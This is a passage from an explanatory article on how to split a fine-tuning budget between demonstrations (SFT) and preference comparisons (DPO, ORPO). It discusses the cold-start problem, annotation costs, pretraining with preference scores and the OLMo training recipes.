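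The result for small budgets may also depend on the training settings. With 500 pairs, two passes and batches of 16, DPO made only about 63 updates, and its learning rate was a tenth of the one for SFT. Learning rates for different losses aren't directly comparable, but so few small updates may not have been enough for the model to learn all it could from the 500 pairs.

### The cold start

Training on comparisons alone worked badly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. On the smaller models, DPO without SFT produced little or no improvement on any task. On the larger ones, summarization and instruction following eventually improved as the team added comparisons, but mathematics improved only modestly.

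The team held the total at 10,000 examples and compared runs with 1,000, 100 and no demonstrations. In mathematics, starting with SFT on less than 10 percent of the budget improved performance by "15 - 20%". The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. For instruction following, the benefit grew more gradually with the number of demonstrations.

To see what had gone wrong, the team read 50 answers to mathematics problems from each of several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The pre-trained model often gave a bare answer, although its instructions asked for numbered steps. After 10,000 comparisons it wrote more steps, but it did not follow the required format and its answers were hardly more accurate. The average lengths show the same difference:

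| Training on mathematics | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 |
| Average in the training data | 457 |

In one problem, two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots. The pre-trained model answered that the boots cost $200. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps correctly but subtracted the $5, which gave $94. After further training on 9,000 comparisons, it gave the correct answer of $104. The model trained only on comparisons began with some algebra and then repeated a line about a total of "38 + 0" until its output ended. The team chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often each kind of error occurred.

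### The reference model and β

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the reference model causes the problem. DPO penalizes movement away from its reference, and a pre-trained model that answers in a few words is a poor reference for step-by-step solutions.

The best model under the DPO objective is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, which shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the reference model writes a step-by-step solution once in 10,000 attempts, and such solutions have a reward advantage of 0.5. Training to this optimum multiplies their odds by e^(0.5/β). That is about 148 when β is 0.1, which raises them to only 1.5 percent of answers, and about 22,000 when β is 0.05, which raises them to 69 percent.

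When the team lowered β on the pre-trained model with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, mathematics performance improved only slightly, which suggests that this penalty is not the whole problem.

The way the team built the pairs suggests another cause. They generated the mathematics solutions with a Llama model already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, so both solutions in a pair probably began in the required format. Suppose both start with the same words u and then continue differently, as v⁺ and v⁻. The log probabilities are

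log π(y⁺ | x) = log π(u | x) + log π(v⁺ | x, u),

log π(y⁻ | x) = log π(u | x) + log π(v⁻ | x, u).

In some comparisons, both responses start with the same opening u, such as "Step 1:". The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model, so the term for u cancels for any β. The comparison teaches the model how to continue a solution that starts with "Step 1:", but doesn't directly train it to start one that way. The SFT loss on a demonstration with this opening includes −log π(u | x), where x is the prompt. If the model gives the opening a probability of 0.001, that term adds 6.9 to the loss, and training quickly raises the probability.

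This explanation is an inference from the loss and the description of the data. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test it, and any pairs whose responses opened in different formats would have taught the model something about how to begin a response. They could test it by adding pairs in which a step-by-step solution is preferred to the pre-trained model's own short answer. If DPO then worked without SFT, the content of the pairs would have mattered more than the reference model.

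The runs without SFT also benefited from 1,000 demonstrations that their budget did not count, which were used to train the model that wrote the solutions. A developer with no demonstrations would have had to obtain the pairs another way.

### A missing representation or an unfamiliar format

The cold start could mean that φ lacked what mathematics requires, in which case the second branch of the rule applies and SFT repaired φ. It could also mean that φ was adequate and the model was unfamiliar with the format. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

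The format explanation seems more likely. A thousand demonstrations removed most of the problem, and that is probably too few to teach a model arithmetic. The pre-trained model also had trouble with the form of the answer, even though it could have copied that from its instructions. But LoRA changes the layers that compute φ, so the demonstrations could have both repaired features and taught the format.

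One test would be to put a few solved problems in the pre-trained model's prompt. A prompt changes no weights, so if accuracy rose to about the level that SFT achieved, the model must already have had the necessary features. Another test would be to freeze φ during the short SFT stage, training only the unembedding layer, and then continue with DPO. If φ was adequate, this should work almost as well as ordinary SFT.

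If the format explanation is correct, the first branch of the rule was wrong for this task, because the representation fitted but the starting parameters θ₀ were too poor for going directly to comparisons to work. Cao and Bayati's theory requires a good starting point. Their guarantee applies only when the label stage has brought every coefficient to within three quarters of β of its true value, where β is the size of the smallest coefficient that matters, not the DPO setting. The search then covers an interval around each estimate, and a worse starting point could leave the true value outside it. In their paragraph on supervised fine-tuning, Cao and Bayati take θ₀ from the pre-trained model without repeating this condition.

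The problem is smaller for a developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model, because someone else has already done the SFT. The first branch is more plausible in that case, but Raghavendra and colleagues started only from pre-trained models.

### Unequal costs

The results so far are based on equal costs for demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each comparison, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, and estimate a ratio between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. The prices they cite give a ratio between 0.75 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so replacing human demonstrations with comparisons may save little or no money.

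They then redrew the results for mathematics and instruction following with the cost of a demonstration relative to a comparison ranging from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. At 2 to 1, a budget of $20 buys about 10,000 demonstrations, or 2,500 demonstrations and 15,000 comparisons. At most ratios, buying some demonstrations first and spending the rest on comparisons worked better. Spending mostly on demonstrations was better only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

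These calculations leave out the cost of producing the responses that evaluators compare. That cost is negligible when a model writes the responses, but it matters if experts have to write both.

### How exact the division has to be

A follow-up study suggests that the exact shares often matter little. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used the same four tasks with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the range of SFT shares that came within a chosen percentage of the best result. With budgets of 5,000 examples or more, the range that came within 10 percent of the best result covered 55 to 75 percent of all possible shares on most tasks.

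If the near-optimal range covers more than half of the interval from 0 to 1, it must include 0.5, so a developer who divides the budget evenly is within the tolerance. The widths are averages over several budgets, however, so an even split could still fall outside the tolerance at some of them.

A tolerance of 10 percent is also generous. On helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 after training with a large budget. Any score above 2.07 is within 10 percent of 2.3, so a division that achieved only a quarter of the possible gain would count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range for this model may only reflect how little any training improved it.

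One proposed method uses the smallest model in a family to choose the split between demonstrations and comparisons. A developer trains that model on five different splits, finds the near-optimal range, and uses its midpoint for the larger model. In the proposal's own experiments, this midpoint was within a 5 percent tolerance for the larger model 94.3 percent of the time.

Raghavendra and colleagues' results support the cold start more clearly than the advantage of SFT at small budgets. They left runs without SFT out of their analysis of unequal costs because these did consistently worse. But below 5,000 examples, their curves were noisy and the ranking of the shares changed with the budget, and they ran most configurations only once. Their threshold of 1,000 examples is therefore best treated as approximate.

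Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from their relative scores. They tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained for, so the best division for a general assistant could differ.

### The apparent conflict with Kickstarter

Cao and Bayati's Kickstarter experiment seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that comparisons became more useful as the budget grew. In the Kickstarter experiment, comparisons helped most when labels were scarce.

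The results at small budgets conflict less than they appear to, because in both studies DPO on passively collected pairs did worse than labels when data were scarce. The Kickstarter method still used 90 percent of its budget for labels, and Cao and Bayati never tried to learn from comparisons alone. When they replaced their active search with a DPO-style fit to passively collected comparisons, this fit did worse than labels alone at every budget.

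The way a method chooses and uses its comparisons may therefore explain the difference. On Kickstarter, the DPO-style fit did better than labels alone at the two smallest budgets when it used the pairs from the active search, and the search itself did better still. But this explanation is an inference from two very different experiments. The experiments on active selection described earlier compared ways of choosing comparisons with one another, not with collecting more demonstrations. A direct test on a language model would compare active selection, random selection and further demonstrations at equal cost, with budgets of a few hundred examples.

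The two experiments also used different kinds of labels. A Kickstarter label is a single noisy number, whereas a mathematics demonstration is a worked solution of several hundred characters, and the team kept only those with a correct final answer. The model trains on every token of a demonstration, so it can learn a format from a hundred of them, while a hundred Kickstarter results are barely enough to identify a few relevant features. We would therefore expect labels to have a larger advantage over comparisons in the mathematics task, even if both experiments had used the same search method.

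At large budgets, the models were limited in different ways. The Kickstarter comparisons could adjust only the features the Lasso had selected, whereas DPO with LoRA could change φ. Demonstrations also become less useful once a model has learned the format and usual steps, because further ones mostly repeat what it already does. The model can still learn from comparisons which of two similar solutions contains a mistake.

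### Training on both signals at once

A developer doesn't have to finish SFT before using comparisons. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), introduced in 2024, combines the two in one loss and needs no reference model. Let P(y | x) be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of y, and let odds(y) = P/(1 − P). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

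L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − λ · log logistic( log[odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻)] ).

The first term is the SFT loss averaged over tokens, with the preferred response as the demonstration. The second is a comparison loss weighted by λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the format is unfamiliar, so that P is 0.10 for the preferred response and 0.09 for the rejected one. The SFT term is then 2.30, about 36 times the comparison term of 0.06. After some training, P might be 0.6 and 0.5, which makes the SFT term 0.51, about 10 times the comparison term of 0.05. The model therefore mostly learns to imitate at first, and the comparison has relatively more influence later. This should reduce the cold-start problem, since the SFT term directly trains the opening words that cancel in DPO.

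With ORPO, the preferred response has to be good enough to imitate. If an evaluator chooses the better of two poor responses, DPO only trains the model to favor the chosen response over the other, but ORPO also trains the model to write the chosen response. Raghavendra and colleagues' scoring would allow such pairs in mathematics, because a wrong solution in the right format can score higher than one in the wrong format.

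Separate stages have the opposite weakness, which is that the model forgets what it learned in the first stage. Suppose the loss on the demonstrations is w² and the loss on the comparisons is (w − 1)², where w is one of the model's weights. SFT brings w to 0. If the developer then trains on the comparisons until their loss stops falling, w ends at 1, and the effect of SFT on this weight is lost. Training on the sum of the two losses brings w to 0.5.

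Demonstrations and comparisons often cover different behaviors. A model might learn from demonstrations to cite sources and then train on comparisons of casual conversation, where citations never appear. The comparison loss does not reward citations, so the model may cite sources less often. DPO limits such changes by using the SFT model as its reference, but only on the kinds of prompt in the comparison data. A developer can also stop the second stage early, or turn it into joint training by mixing in some of the old demonstrations.

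Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics models showed little sign of forgetting. After 9,000 comparisons, their answers were still about as long as those in the training data, and the team describes them as following the expected format. But both stages trained the same task in the same format, so the second stage had little to overwrite. Raghavendra's and Wang's teams tested only separate stages, so their results don't show whether a joint loss would do better with the same data.

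Adding an SFT term to the loss made the Gemma reward models described earlier more accurate on unfamiliar comparisons. This is some evidence for a joint loss, but those models only scored text.

### Preference scores during pre-training

Researchers have also tried introducing preferences before SFT. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and scored the text as they went. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal information, and write Python code that follows a standard style guide. A classifier scored offensiveness, a detector counted items of personal information, and a program counted style violations. Despite the paper's title, they used no pairwise comparisons.

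Conditional training was the most successful method. The team put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score, and trained the model to predict the marked text. They then generated text by starting with the "good" marker, so the model could learn from bad text without producing it by default. Askell and colleagues had used similar tags two years earlier, but to teach a model to judge complete responses.

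Generated text had an average offensiveness score of 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The conditionally trained models for offensiveness and for personal information were also slightly more accurate than ordinary models on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on a set of text-classification tasks, they did almost as well as ordinary models, so the markers did not seem to harm φ. The models trained with scores did less well on a programming benchmark.

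Korbak and colleagues then compared this with ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on scored text, switching either halfway through the data or for the last 10 percent. For personal information, scoring throughout gave an average of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the halfway switch and 0.0023 for the late one. Models trained on scored text throughout also better resisted hostile prompts meant to elicit offensive text or personal information. The team concludes that teaching desirable behaviour from the start is more effective than having a model learn undesirable behaviour and then unlearn it.

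This suggests that preference signals can have a larger effect while φ is forming than afterward. However, the same scorers supplied the training signal and evaluated the results, and the models were tiny by current standards. The method also requires scoring a very large amount of text. A program can check billions of tokens for e-mail addresses, but people could not compare that much text in pairs.

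### The order of training in open models

Most developers of leading models do not publish their complete training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, so their recipes show how one group divides demonstrations and comparisons. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, retrained the stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model in this order.

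*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the sizes for OLMo 2, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives those for Olmo 3:

| | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for SFT | 939,000 | 2.1 million |
| Pairs for DPO | 378,000 | 150,000 |
| SFT share of the two together | 71% | 93% |

The share in the last row is far above the 25 percent that often worked well for Raghavendra and colleagues. But an open model has to learn many tasks and formats, and much of its SFT data comes from existing collections that cost the developer little. Reinforcement learning also follows the comparisons, so they don't have to provide all the training after SFT. In OLMo 2, the reinforcement learning stage used only 29,900 examples, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' own report, describes notable improvements from it.

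The ratio of demonstrations to comparisons in Olmo 3's training data also varies by subject. Conversations from the WildChat dataset supplied about 302,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 pairs for DPO, a ratio of 10 to 1. A dataset on following precise instructions supplied about 137,000 examples and 35,000 pairs, or 4 to 1. These counts don't show that another division would have been worse.

The DPO stage is small, and it also trains the model more lightly than SFT does. *WildTrace* ran SFT for two passes over the data and DPO for one, with DPO's learning rate one-eightieth of SFT's. This fits the idea that comparisons refine a model whose main behaviour is already in place, though it doesn't mean φ stays fixed.

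The later stages of training use far fewer tokens than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, another 150 billion in mid-training and long-context training, and 45 billion, about 0.7 percent of the total, in the stages after that. Korbak and colleagues' late switch used preference scores for 10 percent of training, more than ten times that share.

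### From the regression model to a language model

SFT clearly corresponds to the label stage of Cao and Bayati's framework, and preference fine-tuning to the comparison stage. In the experiments on language models, as in the framework, comparisons work better after a stage of labels.

Cao and Bayati describe RLHF as a fundamentally different setting from their own. RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward, whereas their method estimates one set of true parameters. They consider their framework most relevant to models with a limited number of interpretable parameters, such as the coefficients of a pricing model, where noisy labels are the main difficulty.

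A prompt usually has many acceptable answers. If two replies are equally good and each appears in half of the demonstrations, the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an SFT loss of log 2, about 0.69, even though it never makes a mistake. A developer who treated this loss as label noise would count legitimate variety as error, which would increase σ and make comparisons look more valuable. An evaluator who chose between the two replies at random would be just as misleading. In the regression model, a persistent near-tie means that the midpoint of the candidates is close to the truth. A near-tie between two written replies can mean that both are excellent or that both are equally bad, and there is no midpoint to test next.

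There is also no single θ* for a language model. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding table changes every token's score for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Infinitely many heads are therefore equivalent, and the distance between an estimate and the true head has no meaning. A developer has to measure the distance between outputs instead, for example with the KL divergence, and the (ε, δ) guarantee does not cover that distance.

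Finally, fine-tuning usually changes more than the head. Wang and colleagues used LoRA with rank 32 on the attention layers, which in Llama 3 8B comes to about 27 million trainable weights. With that number as s in the LNCA condition and κ = 1, comparisons would be worthwhile only if σ² exceeded 27 million, in the units chosen for a demonstration's error. Yet a few thousand comparisons improved these models after SFT. Counting weights can't give the right value of s, which is presumably much smaller because training changes the weights together along relatively few useful directions.
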